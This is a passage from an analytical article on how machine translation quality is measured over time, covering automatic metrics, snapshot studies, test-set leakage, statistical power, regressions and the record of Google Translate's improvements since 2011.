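| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The respectable Arabic scores are weak evidence that the metrics work, because Sentinel-src got 76% without receiving the translations. So many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging all of them would produce a similar score. For Serbian, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did far better than the rest, though a second person did better still. One remedy is to name the required language in the prompt, as the WMT25 organisers did with GEMBA, but metrics such as CometKiwi don't take a prompt.

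Trained metrics are also unreliable for languages with few human scores to learn from. Their scores for translations into these languages tend to be low and to vary more between segments. This is why the WMT25 organisers used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except English to Bhojpuri, where its chrF++ score was 28.8, against 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

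Language-model judges also disagree more in such languages. Tencent's team scored translations between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, with both TransRubric and a GEMBA judge based on an open OpenAI model. TransRubric gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 92.2 points and Tencent's older model, Hy-MT2, 79.5. GEMBA ranked them the other way, giving Hy-MT2 69.6 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 67.9.

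### Scoring old output with a new metric

Anyone who has saved a service's output from earlier years can score it with a newer metric. This is better than comparing published scores, since COMET, MetricX and GEMBA have all had several versions. All the saved output needs to be scored with the same version and settings. For a trained metric, a tester should record the exact model, the software version and whether it used a reference. For a language-model judge, the tester should also record the prompt, the model and the date.

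COMET-22 may still not score old and new output equally well. It was trained on translations produced between 2017 and 2019, and the WMT25 and WMT26 results don't show how well it scores output from the statistical systems of 2012. If a service has since begun using a metric to choose its translations, part of any gain in its score will not reflect better translations. Public services probably don't do this, but outsiders can't check, and Google and Microsoft both develop their own metrics.

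Language-model judges add another problem, because translation services now run on language models too. A Gemini judge could favour a Gemini-based Google Translate over its older version for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the *Hy-MT3* tests, TransRubric's scores are the average of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. TransRubric ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in "thinking" mode first out of more than 30 systems, while the GEMBA judge ranked it fourth. DeepSeek's model may be the best, but a tester should use a judge from a different family than the systems under test.

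The ranking of two commercial services also depended on which metric scored them. TransRubric gave the Chinese service iFlytek 73.3 points and Microsoft Translator 71.1, while GEMBA gave iFlytek 69.2 and Microsoft 69.9.

The safest approach is to combine a metric with a small number of human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to translation. People score both systems on some of the segments, and the metric scores everything. The estimated difference in quality is

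λ × A + (H − λ × B),

where A is the metric's difference between the systems on the segments that nobody judged, B is the metric's difference on the judged segments, and H is the human difference on those same segments. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

Suppose a tester has an old and a new snapshot of 2,000 segments, and professionals score 200 segments from each. The metric scores the new snapshot 7 points higher on those 200 segments and 6 points higher on the other 1,800. The professionals score it only 4 points higher. With λ = 1, the estimated improvement is 6 + (4 − 7) = 3 points. The term in brackets corrects for how much the metric overrates the new snapshot.

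Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric is poor. A better metric makes the estimate more precise. The share of human work it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. A useless metric saves no work, but it doesn't make the estimate less precise if the tester chooses λ well.

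The method requires the judged segments to be a random sample of the test set. The human scores from WMT25 would not qualify, because the organisers deliberately picked segments on which the systems differed.

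## How can a service be compared with its own past?

In 1966, the ALPAC committee reported that machine translation samples from ten years earlier were more readable than the latest ones, but the earlier systems had translated "simple, selected" text. *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012) cites this case and contrasts translation with file compression, where an engineer can run a ten-year-old program and a new one on the same file and compare the sizes. Translation quality has no measure as objective as file size, and old releases of commercial services are no longer available.

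### Four designs

| Design | What stays the same | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of one test set, scored together | Text, references, metric | Services may have trained on the text, and the metric may favour one kind of system |
| New study that repeats an old study's text | Text, often references | Scoring settings or judges may differ, and the text has been public for years |
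| Yearly contest with new test sets | Broadly, the task | Texts, competitors and judges change |
| Old and new output judged together | Text, judges | High cost, so usually a small sample |

Snapshots, which are saved translations of the same sentences from different dates, can show that a service's output moved closer to the references on those sentences. Repeating an old study gives weaker evidence if the study includes only a score, because the new researcher has to guess the scoring settings. If the study also includes the output, the researcher can score the old and new translations in the same way. A yearly contest such as WMT shows how a service compares with that year's competitors.

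The best evidence comes from people who judge old and new translations side by side, in random order, without knowing which is which. Graham and colleagues wrote that large companies had long tested new versions this way, often on a fixed set of sentences, but that the method was too expensive for comparing many systems. It works only if someone saved the old output.

In any of these designs, the tester should use the same source text, references, metric version and access route for both releases. The available languages can depend on the access route. In 2026, the Google Translate app translated to and from Dari, a language of Afghanistan, while Google's API translated only from it.

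### Three snapshots of the same sentences

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, sent the same 2,100 test sentences to Google's and Microsoft's APIs in 2023, 2025 and 2026. The sentences came from TICO-19, a public set about medicine and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the tests covered 36 languages to and from English where the services supported them. The researchers then recalculated all the BLEU and chrF++ scores with one version of SacreBLEU. The table shows some of the larger or more puzzling changes in chrF++.

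| Service and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Somali to English | 57.5 | 37.1 | 59.4 |
| Google, Arabic to English | 69.6 | 70.9 | 69.2 |
| Google, English to Brazilian Portuguese | 72.5 | 74.0 | 72.1 |
| Microsoft, Khmer to English | 53.7 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| Microsoft, English to Lingala | 59.0 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Microsoft, English to Pashto | 46.6 | 37.8 | 39.5 |

Google's Somali score rose by 22 points in a year if the comparison starts in 2025, but by only 1.9 points if it starts in 2023. Microsoft's scores on the same sentences barely moved (54.3, 54.4 and 54.7), so neither the text nor the metric caused Google's 2025 dip. Either Google's system was worse that spring or something went wrong when Bansal and colleagues collected the output. They published their data, so other researchers can investigate.

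The Somali scores also show why it is risky to assume that a newer release is better. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) makes this assumption about successive versions of Google Translate because Google tests new versions before releasing them. The paper includes the caveat that the assumption may not always hold.

A second metric can expose mistakes in the data. The study's appendix probably contains a copying error in Google's 2023 chrF++ score for Chinese-to-English translation. The appendix lists the score as 39.76, compared with 64.60 in 2025, but BLEU rose only from 37.7 to 39.6, and 39.76 is also the figure listed for Microsoft's English-to-Chinese output.

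Metrics can also move in opposite directions when a service's output changes. Google's chrF++ score for English to Brazilian Portuguese fell by two points between 2025 and 2026, while its COMET score rose from 0.896 to 0.904. A change of wording can lower chrF++ without adding errors, so these scores don't show whether Google's Portuguese translations got better or worse.

### Putting 2007 and 2012 on one scale

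When Yvette Graham's team studied this question, WMT was still using relative ranking, which couldn't show whether the 2012 winner was better than the 2007 one. The rankings were also becoming less reliable. Agreement between WMT judges, measured with kappa, fell from 0.44 in 2010 to 0.28 in 2012. When judges saw the same pair of translations twice, their agreement with themselves fell from 0.60 to 0.46.

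*Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) compared the output of the best systems from WMT's 2007 and 2012 campaigns in seven translation directions. Crowd workers scored each translation individually on a 100-point scale, an early form of Direct Assessment. Some scored fluency, and others scored adequacy by comparing the translation with a reference. None of them saw the source text.

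To catch careless workers, the researchers put 10 damaged translations in every batch of 100. For the adequacy task, they damaged a translation by deleting a run of words, such as four words from a sentence of 9 to 15. For fluency, they repeated two of the words elsewhere in the sentence. They discarded the work of anyone who didn't reliably score the damaged versions lower. Only 283 of the 542 adequacy workers and 321 of the 557 fluency workers passed. About 99% of those who passed were consistent when they unknowingly scored the same translations again. The method cost about $30 per system.

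The test texts also changed between 2007 and 2012, and the old systems' output existed only for their own year's texts. Graham and colleagues therefore had one current system translate both test sets, and used the difference between its two scores as a measure of how much harder the newer text was:

gain = (best 2012 − best 2007) + (current system on 2007 text − current system on 2012 text)

For adequacy, averaged over the seven directions, this gives (56.0 − 54.0) + (65.0 − 56.7) = 10.3 points.

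| Direction | Adequacy, raw change | Correction for difficulty | Adequacy gain | Fluency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +5.7 | +14.9 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| German to English | +3.3 | +11.0 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| English to Spanish | +4.7 | +7.1 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Spanish to English | −3.3 | +11.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| French to English | −1.2 | +8.7 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| English to French | +5.1 | +2.3 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
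| English to German | 0.0 | +2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | +2.0 | +8.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 |

Czech to English improved the most, partly because it started lowest, with an adequacy score of 41.7 in 2007. English to German hardly improved. The results are for the best research systems of each year, not for any single service.

The correction accounts for 8 of the 10 points of average gain in adequacy. Without it, the best Spanish-to-English system seems to have got worse. The correction assumes that the 2012 text was harder for every system by the same number of points, and that the current system hadn't trained on the 2007 text, which had been public for years. On Czech to English, the current system's BLEU score was 52.3 on the 2007 text and 25.0 on the 2012 text. Graham and colleagues suggest that the tests became harder, especially for language pairs that were already difficult. Training on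 the 2007 text would produce a similar gap. If such training explained the whole correction, the average gain in adequacy would be 2 points.

### Source texts that are already translations

For years, WMT saved money by using the same pairs of texts in both directions. In a Chinese-to-English test, about half of the sentences had originally been written in Chinese. The other half came from English articles that people had translated into Chinese, so the systems were translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, which makes it easier to translate.

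*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) split the human scores from WMT's 2017 and 2018 campaigns by the original language of the text. In all 16 translation directions, the average score was higher when the source was itself a translation. The difference was 1.65 points out of 100 for Russian to English, 12.67 for English to Czech and 18.04 for English to Latvian. Differences in how strictly judges scored can't explain this gap, because each judge scored a similar share of both kinds of text.

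Comparing scores across years can be misleading because the test texts may change. Kocmi and colleagues used only texts originally written in the source language for WMT25. If half the source texts in an older English-to-Czech test had been translated into English, dropping that half would lower the average human score by about 6 points even if the systems hadn't changed.

BLEU scores change less predictably. On translated sources, they averaged 10.0 points higher for German to English but 6.3 points lower for English to German. BLEU's ranking of systems could also depend on which half of the test it used. For Turkish to English in 2018, the correlation between systems' BLEU scores on the two halves was only 0.11. The correlation for human scores was 0.70, and in most other directions it was above 0.9.

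TICO-19 has the same problem when the services translate into English, because the source sentences are themselves translations from English. Bansal and colleagues found that scores were much higher for translation into English than out of it for nearly all languages. They attribute this to the large amount of English training data, but the translated sources may also have contributed. The effect matters less when comparing snapshots, because every release translated the same sentences.

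### Leaked tests and corrected references

Once researchers publish a test set, developers may train on it, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. A service's score can then rise because its model has memorized the reference translations. Bansal and colleagues suspect this has happened where widely used languages have extremely high BLEU scores, above 55. Google's Hindi-to-English output, for instance, scored 58.7 in 2026.

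The TICO-19 test set has been public since 2020, and most of its sentences come from Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed. For translation into English, the reference is the original English sentence, which is probably in the training data of many language models. Later releases have had more chances to train on the test set, so scores can rise steadily even if translation hasn't improved.

The WMT25 organisers used recent texts to reduce this risk. Their English news articles came from February 2025, their social media posts from March and April, and their English fiction was a story that an amateur writer published online in April. The two Japanese stories dated from 1938 and 1942 but had only recently appeared in an online archive.

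Fresh texts are hard to use for studying a service's past, because its old releases never translated them. A researcher who wants both fresh texts and a record of past output needs to write or collect a test set, keep it private, and save the services' translations of it at regular intervals.

References can also favour one release over another. To save money, some test makers use post-edited machine translations as references. In the budget example, Output B ("on monday the panel passed the new budget") needs no correction. If a translator had made the reference by post-editing Output B, the two would be identical, and Output B's BLEU score would be 100 instead of 27.1. A later release that worded the sentence differently would seem worse.

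Post-edited references may be lower in quality too. When Graham and colleagues had crowd workers score Chinese-to-English news translations, human translations made from scratch averaged 80.3 points, post-edited ones averaged 76.6, and the best machine system averaged 76.5.

### When a test is too easy

A test on which services already do well leaves little room to show improvement. *North Small Translate* reports a human evaluation in nine languages, in which annotators found at least one major error in 15.8% of a system's segments on the WMT24 test set and in 24.0% of the same system's segments on the WMT26 set.

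| Language | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| Mexican Spanish | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |

On 500 segments from the WMT24 test, this system would make major errors in about 38 of its French translations. A new release that fixed a quarter of them would improve fewer than ten segments, a change that is hard to distinguish from chance.

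The WMT25 organisers responded by sampling texts for difficulty. They scored every paragraph they had collected with an improved version of Sentinel-src, the metric that uses only the source text. They then averaged the scores for each document, kept the hardest ones, and had people remove any that were garbled. For speech, they dropped 90% of the clips and kept about a third of the rest after checking by hand. For English news, they collected only opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than event reports.

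Selecting test sentences with a program that receives the source text but not the service's translations avoids a bias. If researchers picked sentences that an old release had translated badly, the next release would almost certainly do better on them, because some of the old errors were due to chance, and even a random change would remove them.

Harder tests make it difficult to compare a service's results across years. Suppose a service had the same error rates as the system in the table, and a new release then cut its major errors by a quarter. The old release would have errors in 15.8% of segments on WMT24, and the new one in 18.0% on WMT26. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that the service had got worse.

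One remedy is to have a single unchanged system translate both test sets, as in the 2014 study. An open model could be reused for years. But the table suggests that each language needs its own correction, since the Spanish test set got much harder and the Korean one got easier. Some of these differences may come from the judges, because the two evaluations took place in different months with partly different annotators. The company also changed the labels on the scoring scale, although it argues that this had little effect on how people marked major errors.

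### How many segments are enough?

The power of a statistical test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In their study of translationese, Graham and colleagues calculated the power of the test that WMT used for human scores. They expressed the gap between two systems as the chance that a translation from the better system gets the lower score, which would be 50% if the systems were equally good.

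| Chance that the better system scores lower | Distinct segments needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 44% | About 385 |
| 45% | About 550 |
| 46% | About 825 |
| 47% | About 1,485 |
| 48% | More than 2,970 |

Small updates to a service probably belong near the bottom of the table, so a typical study would miss many of them. A result of "no significant difference" between two releases may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

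More scores for the same sentences don't solve the problem. A 2018 evaluation collected more than 1,600 scores per system, but they covered only 181 different sentences. Scoring whole documents gives judges more context but leaves fewer items to compare. With 55 documents, a researcher would detect a 44% gap only 19% of the time.

In WMT25, people judged about 190 distinct segments per system for English to Japanese. By the same calculation, a test of that size would miss a 44% gap about half the time. The segments were whole paragraphs, so each score may be more informative than a score for one sentence.

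### Better on average, worse in places

Suppose professional translators compare an old and a new snapshot of 500 segments without knowing which is which. They find the new translation better in 180 segments, worse in 120 and equally good in 200. A sign test ignores the ties and asks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split of 180 to 120:

z = (180 − 120) ÷ √(180 + 120) = 60 ÷ 17.3 ≈ 3.5

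Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 2,000 tries, so the new release is better on average. But 120 of the 500 segments (24%) got worse, which engineers call regressions. A company that had checked the old translations of those segments and used them on its website would have good reason to complain about the upgrade.

For *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) wrote 506 short French sentences, each containing one known difficulty. They ran the sentences through Google Translate and DeepL on 5 October 2017 and again on 16 January 2018, and marked, yes or no, whether each translation handled the difficulty correctly.

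Google went from 322 correct sentences to 335 and DeepL from 387 to 392. Google's biggest gain was on idioms that can change form, such as *tourner autour du pot* ("beat around the bush"), from 8 correct out of 24 to 14. But it got worse at some relative clauses and questions. It first translated two of three sentences with *voilà ... que* (used to say how long something has lasted) correctly, but three months later it got all three wrong.

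Most of these categories are too small to support firm conclusions. For example, DeepL's score on word-form differences between the languages fell from 76.7% to 72.1%, a loss of two sentences out of 43. The two researchers also did all the judging themselves, which they acknowledge was not ideal.

Some regressions don't reflect a change in a system's quality. In *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023) trained the same neural model twice at Amazon on the same data, changing only the random numbers that set its starting values. Only about 14% of the translations from English into German were identical, along with 7% of those into Russian and 2% of those into Japanese.

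Two professional annotators then scored the translations from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted a regression only when both annotators agreed that a translation had got worse. The regression rate was 18.0% for German, 16.1% for Russian and 14.9% for Japanese. The researchers averaged the results over both orders of comparison, so about as many translations improved as got worse.

By that measure, much of the 24% in the worked example could come from retraining alone. A count of regressions is therefore hard to interpret without a count of improvements. If 120 segments got worse and 120 got better, average quality hasn't changed, but users will still notice that many translations are different.

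Regressions also appeared on a test with clear right answers. The test uses English sentences whose context shows whether, for example, a doctor is a man or a woman, and checks whether the German or Russian translation uses the right gender. In each language, about 5% of the scored sentences had the right gender before retraining and the wrong one after. These new mistakes made up 17% of the retrained model's gender errors in German.

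Updates to large language models cause regressions too. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of model updates on tasks such as multiple-choice questions and conversation summaries, found more regressions when the overall gain was smaller. If this also holds for translation, the updates with the smallest gains, which are the hardest to detect, would also have the highest share of regressions.

Developers can reduce regressions. Hsu and colleagues had an existing model translate its own training texts, added these translations to the training data, and trained new models on the mixture. The regression rate fell from 18.0% to 7.4% for German and from 16.1% to 10.2% for Russian, with no loss of quality. For Japanese it stayed at about 15%.

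## How much has Google Translate improved?

Google Translate is clearly better than it was in 2011, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much better. Google's own raters saw a large gain when the service moved to neural networks in 2016, and scores on most automatic metrics rose between 2018 and 2024. Google's announcement of the latest change, to Gemini models, included no before-and-after scores for text, and there seems to be no independent comparison of the old and new models.

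### Six test items in 51 languages

The comparison covering the longest period begins with the old statistical system. In *An Analysis of Google Translate Accuracy*, Aiken and Balan (2011) tested all 2,550 translation directions among the 51 languages the service then supported. They needed the same text in every language, so they took six items from Omniglot, a website of common phrases in many languages. Five were short sentences, such as "I love you" and "My hovercraft is full of eels", a Monty Python line. The sixth was the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which makes up 30 of the test's 51 words in English.

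Aiken and Balan scored each translation with BLEU against a single reference translation. As a check on BLEU, two evaluators rated how understandable the 50 translations into English were. Their ratings correlated at 0.53 with each other, and at 0.79 and 0.51 with BLEU.

Aiken and Balan also asked how high a BLEU score had to be for a reader to understand a translation well enough. In an earlier experiment, 75 American students had read passages from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, that Google had translated into English from six other languages. The students averaged 21.9 out of 30, just above the 21 that UCLA's graduate programme required. Aiken and Balan assumed that reading scores rise in a straight line with BLEU, and estimated that 737 of the 1,275 language pairs (58%) were good enough for graduate reading at UCLA. This estimate relies heavily on one group of students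 and on the assumed straight-line relationship.

The exam passages are more useful for showing how much the choice of text can affect scores. Their average BLEU score was 19.7, while the six easy items, translated from the same six languages, averaged 58.8.

Eight years later, Aiken (2019), in *An Updated Evaluation of Google Translate Accuracy*, put the same English text through the neural version of the service. The average BLEU score for translations from English into the other 50 languages rose from 47.4 to 63.7. That is a gain of 16.3 points, or 34%, which is not the same as 34% fewer errors. On a 51-word text, 16 points is about eight more matching words per language. Scores rose for 36 languages, fell for 13 and stayed the same for Danish. These are the largest changes in each direction:

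| From English into | 2011 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 5 | 83 | +78 |
| Malay | 10 | 72 | +62 |
| Latvian | 12 | 73 | +61 |
| Arabic | 0 | 60 | +60 |
| Serbian | 0 | 52 | +52 |
| Romanian | 68 | 53 | −15 |
| Swahili | 76 | 61 | −15 |
| Slovenian | 85 | 68 | −17 |
| Japanese | 26 | 8 | −18 |

Five languages (Arabic, Hindi, Serbian, Thai and Yiddish) scored exactly 0 in 2011, which is hard to believe. Aiken used a version of BLEU that counts only single words, so a 0 would mean that Google got no words right in any phrase, even "I love you". A fault in the scoring is more likely. Serbian, for example, has two alphabets, and a translation in one matches nothing in a reference written in the other. Without these five languages, the average gain is 13.5 points, or 26%.

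The Japanese score is doubtful for a different reason. Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces will treat a whole sentence as one word. Chinese also scored 8 in 2019, down from 17, yet Aiken rated the Chinese-to-English translation 95% understandable and ranked Chinese among the ten best languages overall.

Aiken also had to change the scoring software, because the program from 2011 was no longer available. He chose single-word scoring in the new program to match the earlier study. But the 2011 article describes its scores as taking word order into account, which single-word BLEU doesn't do. If the old program did count longer runs of words, the old scores would be lower for that reason alone.

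Translations into English give a fairer comparison, since English is easy to split into words. In 2011, the six easy items averaged 58.8 when translated from Chinese, German, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Aiken's 2019 scores for the same six languages average 74.2. The gain is 15.4 points, or 26%, although the change of software also affects this figure.

Aiken saw a match with Google's own research as support for his results. Google had reported improvements averaging 69% for six language directions, and Aiken reported 70.2% for the same six. However, Aiken appears to have mistakenly reported the average of his 2019 BLEU scores for those directions (78, 89, 8, 80, 88 and 78) instead of the improvement since 2011. His table gives both years' scores for three of the six directions, from English into Spanish, French and Chinese, and their average is 58.3 in both years.

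The test text is the study's biggest weakness. The rise was statistically significant, but the sample in that calculation was the languages, so the result shows that most languages gained on these six items. It does not show what would happen on other texts, such as the medical instructions researchers have used to test the service separately. The phrases and the Declaration are also on the web in dozens of languages, and Google trains its systems on translated text from the web, so the newer system may have learned some of the correct translations.

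Aiken's article also contains evidence that Google Translate does worse on harder text. It reproduces results from a 2018 study by Benjamin of the Kamusi Project, in which fluent speakers judged Google's translations of 20 English phrases containing the word "out", such as "out of milk" and "like a bat out of hell". Across the same 50 languages, an average of 53% of the translated text was understandable. For the six easy items, which were translated into English, the average was 90%.

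### The switch to neural networks

Google measured the 2016 switch with human raters. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), its researchers compared the new system with the best phrase-based system then running in Google Translate. (A phrase-based system is a statistical one that translates short runs of words and then joins them up.) Raters who were fluent in both languages saw a source sentence with three translations side by side: one from each system and one by a person. They scored each translation from 0 to 6:

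- 0 meant complete nonsense.
- 2 meant that the translation kept some of the meaning but missed significant parts.
- 4 meant that it kept most of the meaning, perhaps with some grammar mistakes.
- 6 meant a perfect translation.

The researchers picked 500 sentences at random from Wikipedia and news websites for each translation direction. The last column below is calculated from the paper's published scores and does not appear in the paper.

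| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap to human closed | Share of the gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
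| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Google summed this up as a cut in translation errors of more than 60%. But the raters scored whole sentences and didn't count errors. The percentages match this formula:

(neural − phrase-based) ÷ (human − phrase-based)

For English to French, the calculation is (5.295 − 4.932) ÷ (5.496 − 4.932), or 64%. So "60% fewer errors" means that the new system closed about 60% of the gap in scores between the old system and a human translator.

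The percentage improvement depends heavily on how good the human translations were. French to English had the smallest gain in points (0.30) but the second-highest percentage, because the old system was already close to the human score. Chinese to English had the largest gain in points (0.57) but one of the lowest percentages. With a perfect score of 6 as the benchmark instead of the human score, the neural system closed about a third of the gap on average. The average score rose about 10%, from 4.58 to 5.02.

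The improvement is solid whichever percentage one prefers. If a single rating typically differs from the average by a full point, the mean of 500 ratings would be off by about 0.04 points, and the smallest gain in the table is seven times that. The human raters could also give credit for a good paraphrase, so the comparison avoids BLEU's problem with systems of different kinds.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The test sentences were isolated and "relatively simplistic", and longer texts and deliberately difficult cases were left for later work. Raters knew both languages but didn't always fully understand a sentence. The human translations averaged only about 5 out of 6, which the paper attributes partly to ambiguous sentences and partly to raters and translators of uneven skill.

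Examples from a related test show how uneven the ratings could be. One English sentence was "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". The phrase-based system's French translation had grammatical mistakes and changed the meaning, but raters gave it a perfect 6, a score the researchers disagreed with. The neural system turned the dog walker into a dog sled and got a 2. In another sentence, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors. The neural system wrote, in good French, that the events had attracted investors. Raters gave this translation a 2 and the phrase-based system's clumsier one a 5.

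That related test used 500 sentences from WMT's 2014 English-to-French test set. The researchers trained a neural system further to raise its BLEU score, which rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human score didn't improve (4.46 before, 4.44 after). Google left this extra training out of the systems it compared for Google Translate, so the gains in the table don't come from tuning to BLEU.

Even raters' scores can't be compared directly between tests. The phrase-based system in the WMT comparison, a research system from the University of Edinburgh, scored 3.87 from English to French. Google's own phrase-based system scored 4.93 on Wikipedia and news sentences. The two tests used different sentences, so the scores don't show that Google's system was a point better.

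### Google's gains in the year to May 2020

Google's next public account, *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020), reported an average gain of 5 BLEU points over the earlier neural models across more than 100 languages. The 50 languages with the least training data gained 7 points on average. VentureBeat's *How Google is using emerging AI techniques to improve language translation quality* dates the gains to between May 2019 and May 2020.

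These averages imply much smaller gains for the bigger languages. Google supported 108 languages at the time. If 50 of them gained an average of 7 points and all 108 gained an average of 5, the other 58 gained an average of about 3.3.

Several changes helped improve Google Translate. Google replaced part of the 2016 network with a transformer, a newer design that usually translates better. It rebuilt the program that collects translated sentences from the web to gather cleaner examples. It also began training first on all its data and then on smaller, cleaner portions.

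Two further methods mainly helped languages with little data. Back-translation creates extra training pairs from ordinary text in a language such as Yoruba. A single very large model that covers all the languages lets Yiddish, for example, benefit from what the model learns from German and Dutch.

Gains of this size are probably real, because BLEU is fairly reliable for comparing two versions of a system from the same team. Google also ran human side-by-side tests on every new model and reported that the results confirmed the gains.

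But outsiders can't check any of these results, because the post doesn't describe the test sentences or the BLEU settings and gives no scores from the human tests. A 7-point gain from 10 to 17 also means something different to a reader of Yoruba than a gain from 30 to 37. Caswell and Liang showed the scores by language over time, but in an animated chart.

They also wrote that the year's gain was comparable to the one from the 2016 switch to neural translation. The two gains were similar in BLEU scores, but probably not in the improvement readers noticed. BLEU tends to undervalue neural systems compared with older statistical ones, so the 2016 switch may have been the larger improvement.

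Caswell and Liang described a change that would hardly affect an average score. When a user entered a row of identical letters in Telugu, a language of southern India, the old model produced "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)", while the new one produced "Sh sh sh" and so on. They also acknowledged that the service still mixed up dialects, translated too literally, and did badly on informal and spoken language and on some subjects.

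### Monthly snapshots from 2018 to 2024

The most detailed independent record comes from *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, by Guojun Wu, Shay Cohen and Rico Sennrich of the universities of Zurich and Edinburgh. The paper uses translations collected from Google Translate every week from May 2018 to March 2024. The test set has 1,371 English sentences, mostly from news, that professional translators had already put into German, Italian, Spanish and Chinese.

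The study dropped Spanish early on because the professional translations from English were very similar to Google's output in the earliest snapshots. If the translators had started from that output, the reference translations would favour the 2018 version. The other four languages gave 12 translation directions.

The output hardly changed from week to week, so the researchers kept about one snapshot a month. They then removed any whose scores were identical on every metric, which left 56 to 63 of roughly 70 for each direction. Google's translations of these sentences therefore changed in most months for almost six years, although Google Cloud's release notes list no quality updates in that period.

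Wu and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure whether scores rose steadily over time. It would be 1 if every new snapshot scored higher than all the earlier ones. Scores on most metrics rose in most translation directions. The four trained metrics that did best, including COMET-22 and CometKiwi, had high correlations throughout. BLEU and chrF scores rose only weakly for English-to-German translation.

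The other measure is how often the newer of two snapshots scored higher. It includes only snapshots less than a year apart, because the newer one would be too easy to identify across a gap of several years. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Metric | All directions | Into English | From English | Into German | Into Italian | Into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% | 79.4% | 72.6% |
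| CometKiwi | 73.4% | 72.1% | 73.9% | 74.8% | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| chrF | 71.4% | 74.5% | 57.8% | 60.4% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| BLEU | 68.2% | 71.7% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 68.9% | 76.4% |

The newer snapshot scored higher in 73.9% of pairs on COMET-22 and in 68.2% on BLEU. These percentages measure how consistently the scores rose, not by how much. A service that improved slightly every month would get a higher percentage than one that improved greatly once and then stayed the same.

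The metric scores alone can't prove that Google Translate improved, because Wu and colleagues assumed that it had. They wanted to find out which metrics are good, so they gave a metric credit whenever it preferred the newer output. Treating the scores as evidence of improvement requires trusting the metrics, so using the same data for both purposes would be circular.

Still, some of the evidence doesn't depend on that assumption. BLEU and chrF only compare strings, and in most translation directions they scored newer output as closer to a human translation written years before. The references were also less openly available than most public test sets, because the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data to researchers, licenses them. Metrics that work in different ways mostly moved in the same direction, which would be unlikely if quality had not changed.

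German is the exception. The newer German output scored higher on BLEU only 56.3% of the time, but higher on COMET-22 76.4% of the time. One explanation is that Google's German improved in ways that don't show up when output is compared with the particular wording of the human references. In an experiment that supports this, Wu and colleagues replaced the human references with DeepL translations, and newer English-to-German output then scored higher more often on every metric. Google's newer German was apparently becoming more like DeepL's, which could be a sign of better translation or only of two neural systems coming to translate in similar ways.

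Progress may have slowed. The researchers repeated the comparison on a window of 36 snapshots that moved from the oldest to the newest. In at least 7 of the 12 directions, each metric became less likely to score the newer snapshot higher as the window moved forward. Wu and colleagues take this as support for an earlier finding that metrics become less reliable as translations get better. The same pattern would appear if Google's monthly gains were shrinking, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

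### Snapshots since 2024

The study's results stop in March 2024, more than a year and a half before Google announced Gemini text translation. According to the paper, data collection continues, so a longer series may eventually appear. For now, the snapshots by Bansal and colleagues, which run to 2026, are the nearest thing to a continuation.

Somali had the largest swing in the data. The test also includes nine languages used across whole regions, such as Arabic, French and Swahili, and eight others with many speakers in Asia, such as Bengali and Tamil. Google's scores for both groups rose slightly in 2025 and then fell across the board in 2026. From English to Tamil, for example, chrF++ went from 54.2 to 56.1 and then to 53.1. Scores for most of the languages with less training data barely changed, although translation into English improved from Khmer in 2025 and from Kurmanji, a Kurdish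 language, in 2026.

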